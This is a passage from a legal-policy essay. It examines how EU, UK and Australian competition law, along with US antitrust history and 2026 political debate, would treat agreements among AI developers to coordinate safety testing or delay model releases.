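Some agreements restrict competition "by object", meaning they are harmful enough by nature that nobody has to prove their effects. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that a plan by Irish beef processors was such an agreement. The industry had too many slaughterhouses, so the processors agreed to cut capacity by about a quarter, and those that stayed in the industry would pay those that left. The Irish agriculture minister's task force had recommended reducing capacity. The Court held that the processors' wish to rescue a troubled industry did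 not take their plan outside Article 101(1).

Developers probably could not rely on *Wouters* (2002) to defend a coordinated delay. In that case, the Court let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule protected the proper practice of law. But in *European Superleague* (December 2023), the Court held that this reasoning cannot justify a restriction by object, and a coordinated delay would probably be one.

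The developers would still get a hearing under Article 101(3), which lifts the ban from agreements that meet four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

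In Europe, any type of agreement can in principle be exempted, even a restriction by object, so there is no equivalent of the US per se rule. The developers would have to prove that their agreement qualifies.

### Whom to ask in Brussels

Until 2004, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement and ask for an individual exemption. The EU then abolished that system, and companies now assess their own agreements against the four conditions. Constantin's conclusion that Europe has no waiver to grant is right about formal exemptions, but the Commission kept some weaker tools and one strong one.

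The European Commission's strong clearance tool is Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, which lets it declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires it. Companies have no right to apply for such a decision, and the Commission is not known to have made one.

Developers can ask the European Commission for a guidance letter under a notice it revised in October 2022. The question must be novel or unresolved, and the answer must be useful beyond the case at hand. The Commission does not answer hypothetical questions, but companies can ask about an agreement before they carry it out if their plans are far enough advanced. It normally refuses if the same issue is before the EU courts, or if a competition authority or national court is already dealing with the agreement. It publishes its letters with business secrets removed.

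In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidance letters answering a port operator's question about buying electric equipment jointly with competitors and carmakers' question about negotiating patent licenses as a group. A guidance letter does not bind national courts, and the Commission can review the agreement again later, though it will take its letter into account. This makes a guidance letter similar in strength to a US business review letter.

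The Commission has also written comfort letters in an emergency. On 8 April 2020 it sent one to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers, whose members wanted to prevent shortages of hospital medicines for COVID-19 patients. They planned to compare stocks and capacity and to decide together which factories would make which medicines. The Commission accepted this on several conditions. The project had to be open to any manufacturer, and the companies had to keep minutes and send them to the Commission. They could exchange confidential information only when strictly necessary, and they could not discuss prices.

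A second letter, in March 2021, is closer to Amodei's request for permission to hold conversations. It covered an event where vaccine developers could meet companies with spare factory space, and the Commission set rules on what competitors could tell each other there. The Commission could set similar rules for a meeting about dangerous incidents in AI testing. But both pandemic letters, like the American ones, were for companies trying to produce more.

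### Research and standards

The Commission also issues block exemptions, which are regulations that exempt a whole class of agreements without an application. They bind courts, so they give firmer protection than the US safety zones did. The current research exemption, Regulation 2023/1066, runs until 2035 and counts technical testing of products as research. If the partners already compete, their combined market share must not exceed 25%. Of the five invented developers, only the two smallest could meet that limit.

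The Commission's draft would also have exempted some projects only if at least three competing research efforts existed outside them, much like the old US research zone. The Commission dropped this requirement from the final version, but it can withdraw the exemption from a project that harms competition in innovation.

The exemption does not cover an agreement to delay a release. The regulation's recitals, which Felstead quotes, list "a quicker launch" of new products among the ways joint research benefits consumers. Apart from limited exceptions for joint production and sales, an agreement that restricts the partners' output loses the exemption entirely, including for its harmless parts. Developers who want to combine joint testing with a promise to wait would therefore do better to put the two in separate agreements.

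Larger groups have to rely on the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These contain a soft safe harbour for ordinary technical standards as well as for sustainability standards, although Constantin describes them as offering one only for the latter. A standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone has access to it on fair terms. Five developers could write a common test for hacking ability under those conditions, whatever their market share. They would lose that protection if they promised each other not to release a model that failed.

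The sustainability chapter's objectives include human rights and resilient infrastructure as well as the environment, so developers could argue that it covers protecting power grids from AI-assisted attacks. Its safe harbour requires that the procedure be open and voluntary and that companies remain free to set themselves a higher standard. The standard must also either cause no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or involve companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. All five developers together would exceed that share, so they would have to meet the price and quality test, and customers who waited six months for a better model could argue that quality had fallen.

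### A coordinated delay under the four conditions

Suppose the five developers plan the same six-month delay as in the request to the Justice Department, for models with strong hacking abilities.

The developers must first show a benefit that others can verify. Suppose the delay costs European subscribers €500 million in lost use of better models, and a major attack would cost Europe €20 billion. If the delay cuts the chance of an attack from 4% to 1%, the expected benefit is 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million, which exceeds the cost. If it cuts the chance only to 2%, the benefit is €400 million, which is less than the cost, and the delay fails the test. Nobody can measure these probabilities nearly that precisely. The developers could strengthen their case by showing what the six months are for, such as giving hospitals time to repair flaws that the model has already found.

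Consumers must then receive a fair share of the benefits, and the Commission interprets this condition narrowly. Under the 2023 guidelines, benefits to society count only to the extent that they reach the customers the agreement harms, and those customers must substantially overlap with the people who benefit. In the Commission's examples, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, but European shoppers who pay more for clothes made from sustainable cotton don't benefit from the reduced use of pesticides and water where the cotton grows.

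AI developers have an advantage here because so many Europeans use their products. But if subscribers would bear 60% of the losses from an attack, only €360 million of the €600 million would count, less than the €500 million subscribers would lose by waiting. The worldwide benefits, which are the main reason for a worldwide delay, would count very little.

To show that the restriction is indispensable, the developers would have to explain why each of them could not wait alone. The guidelines accept that a company might hold back from a responsible step because competitors would take advantage of it, which is the developers' argument. They are less helpful where the law already requires the result, because each company must then comply on its own. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report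 serious incidents since August 2025, according to Constantin. The Commission could tell the developers to meet those duties separately. The developers could answer that Article 55 sets no waiting period, but they would still have to explain why they needed six months rather than three.

The last condition may be the easiest to meet, even though the agreement covers the whole market. The guidelines allow an industry-wide agreement if the companies still compete strongly on something important, and the five would keep competing on price and on the quality of their existing models. A short loss of competition is also acceptable if it has no lasting effect. An indefinite pause on training would be much harder to defend, because frontier developers compete mainly over their next model.

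Such a delay might survive if it were short and aimed at a particular threat, and if outside evidence supported it. A general agreement to slow down would probably fail the first condition.

### The washing-machine agreement

The best European precedent for allowing companies to withhold products is *CECED*, a 1999 Commission decision named after the European association of household appliance makers. The association's members, who sold more than 90% of the washing machines in Europe, agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient models, which accounted for roughly a tenth of sales. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object, since it removed a choice some customers wanted and raised some manufacturers' costs, but exempted it until the end of 2001.

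The Commission estimated that a buyer who paid more for an efficient machine would recover the difference through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending on electricity prices and how often the machine ran. Using less electricity would also reduce pollution from power stations, and the Commission estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It added that this would give consumers a fair share of the benefits even if individual buyers saved nothing.

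It also thought that publicity and energy labels alone would achieve less. The manufacturers made no agreement on prices or total output, and they kept competing on price, brand and technical performance.

Supporters of an AI exemption can cite the Commission's statement about benefits to society in its 1999 *CECED* decision. If avoiding pollution can justify a limit on output, then in principle so can preventing deaths, particularly because the EU treaties require a high level of health protection in all EU policies. But the Commission's reasoning has changed somewhat since then, and under the 2023 guidelines it would look for a benefit large enough to compensate the buyers themselves. No EU court ruled on the *CECED* reasoning, so developers could ask one to adopt it.

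The facts are less helpful to AI developers. The appliance makers replaced their worst machines with better ones, whereas developers who delay a release keep their best models from customers. The danger of an unreleased model is also a matter of judgment, while an engineer can quickly measure how much electricity a washing machine uses.

The decision would be a much better fit for an agreement among developers to withdraw old models that fail a common safety test when safer models of similar ability are already on sale. Customers would lose a little choice but immediately get a better product, as they did with the washing machines.

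### The United Kingdom

UK law has its own version of Article 101, with the same four conditions. In October 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on environmental agreements that goes further than the Commission's. When an agreement helps combat climate change, the CMA counts the benefit to everyone in the UK, whether or not they buy the product. If it applied that approach to the figures above, it would count all €600 million of benefit, and the delay would pass. For other environmental agreements, the CMA still counts mainly the benefit to customers in the market concerned.

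The CMA justified the exception by the size and urgency of the threat and by the UK's binding climate commitments. Supporters of AI safety agreements could also argue that the threat they address is large and urgent, but they have no equivalent of the UK's legal net zero emissions target, which showed the CMA that Parliament had already decided how much the benefit was worth.

The guidance comes with an informal advice service, which the CMA calls an open-door policy. Companies bring the CMA a plan and their own assessment of it, and officials tell them about any concerns. The CMA publishes a summary of its advice so that others can use it. Supermarkets that wanted to make joint long-term commitments to buy Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa were among the first to benefit. The CMA will not fine companies that told it everything relevant and dealt with its concerns, even if it later decides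 that their agreement was unlawful. This assurance does not stop customers from suing, and UK law allows class actions on behalf of everyone who does not opt out.

The CMA's policy would be a good model for AI safety because it gives companies a quick answer and a promise they can show their boards. It currently covers only environmental agreements, but the CMA also writes guidance for particular sectors. In March 2026 it explained how universities could cooperate as their finances worsened, according to *Competition* (2026), a monthly survey by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The CMA could issue similar guidance for AI developers without new legislation, at least on testing and warnings.

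The business secretary has a much stronger power under the Competition Act 1998, and can order that the ban does not apply to certain agreements if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020 the government used this power to let supermarkets coordinate on stock, staff and limits on purchases, though not on prices. An order can also apply retroactively. It would protect developers from private claims under UK competition law, because customers cannot sue under a ban that does not apply, and it would not require a new act of Parliament. The government has kept such orders for matters like food supply and defence, and a minister who made one for AI developers would have to explain publicly why the danger was comparable.

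### Authorisation in Australia

Australia's authorisation procedure comes closest to what most people mean by a waiver. Under the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, companies can apply to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) for authorisation. If they get it, neither the ACCC nor anyone else can take them to court under the competition provisions it covers. The ACCC can authorise even cartel conduct, which can otherwise lead to prison sentences.

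Before authorising an agreement that limits output, the ACCC must be satisfied that the public benefit is likely to outweigh the harm. In 1976, the Australian tribunal that reviews its decisions defined a public benefit as "anything of value to the community generally", so the ACCC could count a lower risk of catastrophe, whether it protected subscribers or people who had never used AI. The US Supreme Court rejected the engineers' similar argument about public safety in 1978.

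An application goes through these steps:

1. The companies describe the conduct, the participants, and the benefits and harms they expect, and pay a fee of A$7,500.
2. The ACCC puts the application on a public register and asks customers, competitors and others for comments. Applicants can ask it to keep sensitive details confidential.
3. It publishes a draft decision, and anyone affected can ask for a conference to discuss it.
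4. It makes a final decision within six months of the application. If it misses that deadline and the applicants have not agreed to an extension, the authorisation takes effect automatically.
5. Anyone with a sufficient interest, such as a startup, can ask the tribunal to review the decision.

The ACCC can attach conditions to an authorisation and usually sets an end date. Unlike a US business review letter, an authorisation can also cover companies that join later on the same terms. The ACCC can revoke it if the companies gave false information or broke a condition, or if circumstances have materially changed. It cannot authorise past conduct.

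The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can grant interim authorisation while it considers an application, which helps when a danger is moving too fast for a six-month wait. In March 2020 it let supermarkets work together on supplies almost immediately, on condition that they did not agree on prices.

The ACCC has used the procedure for restrictions that protect health. For decades, it and its predecessor allowed makers of infant formula to agree not to advertise it to the public, since advertising can discourage breastfeeding. In 2025 the ACCC refused to renew the arrangement because it was no longer satisfied that a voluntary agreement with gaps in its coverage did enough good. Developers who agreed to delay releasing a model could face the same objection if a major competitor did not join. The ACCC would compare what would likely happen in Australia with and without the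 agreement, and if a Chinese developer was likely to release a similar model during the delay, the benefit might be too small.

Australian authorisation has no force abroad, but it could still be useful because it would give the developers a detailed assessment by an independent authority. They could submit the assessment to regulators in Brussels or London, though US plaintiffs could also read it because it would be public.

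| Procedure | Who decides | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Main obstacle for a coordinated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidance letter | European Commission | No | Benefits to people who are not customers count for little |
| UK informal advice | CMA | No, but the CMA promises not to fine | The present policy covers only environmental agreements |
| UK exclusion order | Business secretary | Yes, under the UK ban on restrictive agreements | The reasons must be exceptional and compelling |
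| Australian authorisation | ACCC | Yes, under the competition provisions it covers | The developers must prove a net benefit in public |

The developers would have to keep their applications consistent, since each authority can read what the others publish. They should also ask every authority to clear the same agreement. If the ACCC limited delays to three months and the European Commission accepted six, only a delay of up to three months would be safe worldwide.

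### What European and British officials said in 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made the most encouraging statement. On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, she told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). She gave no date for the meeting and named no companies (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, 2026).

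A government's invitation to meet does not give developers clearance, because European law protects companies that a government compels to restrict competition but not those it only encourages, as in the case of the Irish beef processors. Developers who accept the invitation should ask the Commission's competition officials for written rules before the meeting, like those vaccine makers had in 2021.

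Those officials may be harder to persuade. Two days before the speech, Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president for competition, warned about the high concentration of economic power and called for European regulation to spot problems with AI quickly (laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026)). She also wanted the EU to keep its rules for AI and large technology companies even if they caused conflict with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026). According to Law360's summary of her position that month, competition in AI reduces risk. Stanciuc reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had made a similar point about developers' incentives. An official who believes that competition reduces risk will doubt that a delay has any safety benefit to weigh.

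The French and German governments were openly skeptical of US calls for an AI slowdown. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) quotes the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, as saying he could "clearly see their self-interest" in making everyone behind them slow down. Germany's digital ministry called a halt to AI development unrealistic because Europe needs its own technology. Mistral, the French company with the best prospects of building a European frontier model, accused established companies of using the moment to consolidate their position. France and Germany don't decide what the Commission clears, but their national competition authorities can apply Article 101 themselves, and Mistral could complain to any of them.

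Loeve and colleagues reported that Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt, objected to a few large companies deciding what is dangerous, choosing the inspectors and demanding an exemption from competition law. The developers could meet part of his objection by letting a public body choose the inspectors. Some opponents of a slowdown would accept inspectors. For example, Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted AI to speed up but endorsed Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators.

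British statements pointed toward regulation. In September, Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported Andy Burnham as saying that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. In October, the government warned that Britain could not rely on technology giants to police their own systems, and ministers were preparing new safety measures (Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves*). Neither statement was about competition law, but a government that holds this view is more likely to impose a delay itself than to let developers negotiate one. Developers would not need an exclusion order for a delay that the government imposed.

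By early December 2026 no developer had reportedly asked the Commission, the CMA or the ACCC to clear a safety agreement.

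## How safety exemptions have been captured or abused

Kersting did not want a few large companies to decide what is dangerous, and his objection applies equally to American and European waivers. Economists call this problem capture, in which firms steer the rules or regulators that govern them to their own advantage. A waiver for AI safety could go wrong in four ways, each with a sign that outsiders could look for.

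| Danger | How it could happen in AI | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| A cover for ordinary collusion | Developers use safety meetings to agree on how good their products will be | They discuss or restrict things that the stated risk does not require |
| Standards that shut out rivals | Large developers write a test that a startup's model fails for reasons unrelated to danger | People with competing products write or interpret the rule, and it prescribes a design instead of a result |
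| Suppression of safety technology | Developers agree that none of them will introduce a costly safeguard before the others | Every company adopts a safeguard on the same date, and none advertises better safety |
| Political clearance | Officials approve a plan for the administration's friends and refuse a similar one to its critics | Senior officials overrule the specialist staff without giving reasons |

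These signs are reasons to investigate, not proof. Carmakers also introduce a safeguard on the same date when a law requires it.

Companies in other industries have colluded, shut out rivals and held back better technology while supposedly working on safety or cleaner air. None of the companies described below had an antitrust exemption, so officials and injured competitors could act against them. An exemption might have protected some of them.

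### The German carmakers' tanks

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A bigger AdBlue tank lets a car clean more exhaust between refills, but it costs more and takes up space.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about systems that use AdBlue to clean diesel exhaust. The European Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on tank sizes, how far a car should travel between refills, and how much AdBlue it would use on average. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean their exhaust better than the law required, although all had the technology to do so.

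In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had told the Commission about the cartel. The carmakers had only restricted technical development, without fixing prices or dividing customers. The Commission had never punished a cartel of that kind before, so it reduced the fines.

The Commission also told the companies that it had no concerns about them standardizing the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discussing the liquid's quality, or developing dosing software together. The companies had therefore done useful technical work on the same equipment that their cartel involved.

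AI developers could similarly move from writing a lawful safety test to agreeing on a limit to safety. Suppose five of them meet to write a common test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests. They notice that stricter filters also annoy ordinary customers, and agree that a 95% refusal rate is good enough. The test was lawful, but the agreement limits how safe their models will be. A safety standard should set a minimum and leave each company free to exceed it, so an official who reads the minutes should look for any understanding about how much safety is enough.

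### The boiler code and the electrical code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the time of *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The code required boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a newer company, sold one with a short time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

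A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, and they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote a reply suggesting that such a device might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply to warn customers away from Hydrolevel, which later went out of business.

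The Supreme Court held, six to three, that ASME was liable even though the society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. ASME had given its volunteers the authority of its name and was in the best position to prevent them from misusing it.

This damage required no change to the code itself. AI standards will need far more interpretation than a boiler rule, because terms such as "dangerous autonomy" have no settled meaning. If a startup asks whether its new method of controlling a model meets a standard, an engineer from a competing developer should not write the answer.

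In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), companies took control of a vote on an electrical code. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the code, and many governments adopt it as law. It allowed steel pipes for electrical wiring, and Indian Head wanted it to allow plastic ones too. An expert panel agreed, but the final decision was up to the members at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

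Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipe for wiring, worked with other steel companies to pack the meeting, recruiting 230 new members and paying more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. Allied's recruits included a sales director's wife and staff who did not sell electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390.

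The steel companies had a safety argument, since plastic pipes might burn and give off toxic fumes, and they had broken none of the association's rules. But a jury put Indian Head's loss at $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court upheld the finding of liability by seven votes to two. The Court rejected the argument that the companies were in effect lobbying the governments that would adopt the code, because the Noerr-Pennington protection for lobbying did not extend to packing a private body whose members had money at stake.

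An AI standards body with open membership could have the same problem. Frontier developers have thousands of employees who could join, and a startup with 40 people could never outvote them.

### Carmakers and smog

In 1955 the leading American carmakers agreed to share their pollution-control patents free of charge. Southern California had severe smog, and sharing the technology looked like a public-spirited way to reduce it.

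In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing over cleaner cars. According to the complaint, they had agreed not to announce or install any pollution control before a date they had all accepted. If one had fitted a better device early, the others would have had to pay to catch up.

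The department's most telling allegation was that the carmakers had agreed to tell California officials they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June 1964, California approved four devices made by outside companies. The carmakers soon announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models after all.

The companies settled later in 1969, before trial and without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and required them to license the relevant patents for free.

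Safeguards can also make an AI model slower or more expensive. If one developer found a reliable way to monitor its agents that made every task cost 10% more, its competitors would have a reason to want it to delay using the method. They could call the delay "further testing", which outsiders would find hard to disprove. The carmakers' timetable changed once someone else had a working device, so independent safety researchers may protect the public better than any rule about meetings.

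A coordinated delay could also hold back safeguards by accident. Developers often introduce new safeguards with a new model, so postponing the model keeps customers on the old one, with its known flaws.

### Political control of the Antitrust Division

The historical cases involved misuse by companies, but officials can also misuse a clearance procedure by granting protection to allies and refusing it to critics. Events at the Justice Department in 2025 and 2026 made this a practical concern.

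Gail Slater became head of the Antitrust Division in 2025. That July, two of her top deputies lost their jobs after they clashed with lobbyists for Hewlett Packard Enterprise, as ABA Journal reported. The company wanted to settle the division's lawsuit over its $14 billion purchase of a competitor, and the attorney general's chief of staff pushed the settlement through. Critics feared that the president could use antitrust enforcement to reward or punish companies. In January 2026 the department let the property company Compass buy a rival against the recommendation of Slater and the division's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Chief’s Exit Shakes Up Private Litigants, States*. Slater's deputy quit in February, and officials forced Slater out days later, as Semafor reported. The law firm Proskauer concluded from press reports that the dispute was more about who controlled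 the cases than about legal doctrine.

In June Attorney General Todd Blanche signed a memo that let Woodward exercise the powers of the division's head, according to Rajan (2026). Law360 reported that the department made no formal announcement and that nobody consulted the Senate, which normally confirms the division's head. President Trump chose Adam Candeub for the job. Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence* reported that several Democrats challenged his independence at his confirmation hearing. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* reported that observers saw a pattern of Woodward intervening in pending criminal cases against corporations. Such intervention matters to anyone relying on a business review letter for reassurance about prosecution.

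Woodward defended his role by saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. Voters choose the president and can remove him, but they cannot remove a career lawyer who makes a bad decision. If Woodward is right, though, a company that asks the department for a legal judgment should also expect a political judgment.

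The department is also investigating whether the White House television pool broke antitrust law by halting its coverage of Trump, according to Law360's *DOJ Investigating White House TV Pool For Halting Coverage*. Competing broadcasters who jointly stop doing something may have an antitrust problem, so the theory is not absurd. But an investigation of people who offended the president will look like retaliation whether or not it is. AI developers who jointly withheld a model that the administration wanted released could face a similar investigation.

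Developers could once have asked the FTC for an opinion more independent than the Justice Department's. A Supreme Court decision has since left the two agencies equally beholden to the White House, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, says that during a public event in September the president phoned Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, and said the push for a slowdown was politically motivated.

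This evidence concerns mergers, prosecutions and a boycott, and nobody has reported that an official granted or refused a business review letter as a political favor. But the same leaders would decide whether to grant a letter, with less public scrutiny than a $14 billion merger gets.

### The 2007 case against exemptions

The Antitrust Modernization Commission, a 12-member body Congress created to review antitrust law, counted about 30 statutory exemptions in its April 2007 report. It recommended that Congress disfavor exemptions and grant new ones only rarely.

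The commission's main argument was that a few companies enjoy the benefits of an exemption while the public shares the cost. If an exemption cost 50 million subscribers $2 a year each and five developers kept the money, each developer would gain $20 million a year. A developer could afford excellent lobbyists to defend the exemption, while each subscriber would lose too little to spend time opposing it. This also explains why bad exemptions last, and why the commission wanted each new one to have a sunset clause unless there was a compelling reason to omit it.

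The US government can give international airline alliances immunity from antitrust law, a current example of how much an exemption can matter. In a speech that discussed cases involving such immunities, Kallay (2025), the official who later restarted the business review program, spoke of the "enormous effect" government intervention can have on competition.

The commission wanted Congress to ask:

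- whether the conduct could lead to antitrust liability at all
- how much the exemption would probably harm consumers
- whether a particular goal of society is more important than the benefits of competition

It put the burden of proof on those who want an exemption. They should show that their goal outweighs the loss to consumers and that the exemption is the least restrictive way to achieve it. Congress should build a public record and consult both antitrust agencies before deciding.

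A shared database of model vulnerabilities would probably fail the first of these tests, because developers can already run one lawfully. A coordinated delay would easily pass it, but its supporters would have much more trouble showing that an exemption is the least restrictive way to reduce the danger, because Congress could order the delay itself. Their best answer is that Congress has not done so and the danger may arrive before it acts.

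The commission was thinking mainly of industries that wanted relief from competition for economic reasons, not of catastrophes, but its tests could also justify an exemption to prevent one. If developers could produce good evidence that a delay would prevent many deaths, that benefit would outweigh cheaper subscriptions.

### Do the developers want a moat?

On 15 September 2026, FTC chair Ferguson gave the first public indication of how the Trump administration viewed Amodei's request, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Speaking at Georgetown University, he said he was giving a personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. He objected to companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said the regulations would be "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that combining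 them with an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". The administration made the same accusation in October when it called the companies' request "moat-digging", Law360 reported.

Amodei answered the part about regulation in a post on X to the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and help their smaller competitors. It supported SB 53, the California law that is lighter on small developers, and it has argued for stricter government tests for frontier models than for less capable ones. In its preferred version of pacing, only the companies with the very best models would slow down, and everyone else could keep catching up.

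An exemption that let the leading AI companies restrain only themselves would probably be a poor way to protect them from competition. When a group of companies holds back its products, competitors outside the group usually gain, because they can serve customers who are tired of waiting. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped at some level of ability for a year, Mistral could use that year to catch up.

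But Ferguson was worried about the combination, and the answer to that worry is weaker. A challenger might catch up with the leaders and then be forbidden by regulation to pass them. It would have an equally good model but not their customers, cash or computing power. Amodei also described only Anthropic's preferred version, and the other developers might negotiate a different one. A drafter can test the accusation by checking whom each restriction binds, because a restriction that applies only to the companies that asked for it does not shield them from competitors.

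### Can companies slow down alone?

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the developers to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. He accused them of pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought product liability, which lets people sue over unsafe products, would discipline them better than an approval process. In a later interview reported by 凤凰网, he said making products safe was a basic duty that the companies seemed to be using as a bargaining chip.

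Sacks is right about the law, but competition still discourages a company from slowing down alone. Suppose two developers would split a market equally if both continued or both slowed down, earning $10 billion each. If only one slowed down, it would earn $4 billion and the other $16 billion. Suppose each developer that continues also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each of them $60 billion. The table subtracts the expected cost of the disaster from their earnings.

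| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A $10bn, B $10bn | A $1bn, B $13bn |
| A continues | A $13bn, B $1bn | A $4bn, B $4bn |

A is $3 billion better off if it continues, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and end up with $4 billion, though both would prefer the $10 billion they could have had by slowing down together. Felstead calls the likely result a race to the bottom on safety. An article in Lawfare adds that fear of antitrust law is dangerous if it deters companies from cooperating when competition already rewards them for cutting corners.

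Sacks partly conceded the point when he wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it". Less than a week later, the *Buist* plaintiffs sued over an alleged agreement much like the one he described.

Product liability could make A slow down alone. If A had to compensate outsiders for a disaster it caused, a 5% chance of paying more than $60 billion would outweigh the $3 billion it gains by continuing. This could work well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. But in the example A would already have lost $60 billion of its own, so it might be bankrupt before anyone sued. Liability therefore deters least for the disasters that developers cite when they ask for a waiver.

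The supporters' argument has a weakness too, because it applies equally well to an ordinary cartel. Two bakeries would both earn more if they kept prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other, and customers benefit because neither bakery can trust the other to hold its price. The argument for an AI exemption therefore depends on showing that people outside the agreement would gain from it. To show this, developers need evidence about the danger, which a table of their own profits doesn't provide.

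### Motives and inspectors

Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse and offered their plan for safety talks as a temporary arrangement "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They evidently distrust both the companies asking for a waiver and the officials who would grant it.

Developers can reply that "ruse" is too strong a word for a request that covers a delay, since they can't agree on one today without legal risk. The word better fits the claim that companies cannot even talk to each other, since OpenAI had spent several weeks in such talks. The developers' motives matter less if they have to prove what an agreement is for.

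The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic anyway, partly because the government would require everyone to run the tests Anthropic already runs. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale of shares.

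Karpf's best argument is that embedded evaluators would have reasons to please the company they evaluate. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for $80,000 would eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's funders paid evaluators as much as Anthropic pays its staff, the evaluators would have a different reason to keep the company happy. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. He also quotes a critic who says that METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei suggested, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority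 it has.

Like Karpf, Sacks has doubted METR's independence, though the two agree on little else. According to 凤凰网, he would support transparency and audit standards as long as the auditors had no ties to AI companies.

Amodei can fairly answer that he does not want the industry to police itself alone. He supports government testing before release and Demis Hassabis's idea for a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. He argues that fair institutions can spread power instead of concentrating it, much as courts protect weak people better than a mob does. By November he had also proposed legislation. None of this stops companies from paying their own evaluators, but a government could by charging developers a fee and hiring the evaluators itself. Karpf's objection is therefore a good reason to reject evaluators whom the companies choose and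 pay, but a weaker reason to reject a waiver that puts the evaluators under public control.

### What drafting can and cannot prevent

Drafters can do the most about standards that shut out rivals. They can keep interested companies from interpreting the rules, limit each company's votes, and require tests that measure how a model behaves instead of how its developer built it. An excluded company also needs to keep its right to sue, because Allied Tube won its vote without breaking the standards body's rules.

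They can also do much to curb ordinary collusion by limiting the protected subjects and making companies keep records. It is harder to find out when companies ignore the limits. The Commission learned about the AdBlue cartel from Daimler, which saved €727 million by confessing. A company whose conduct is exempt has no reason to confess because it has no fine to avoid. An exemption therefore needs clear limits, with full penalties for anything outside them, so that a nervous participant still gains by going to the authorities first.

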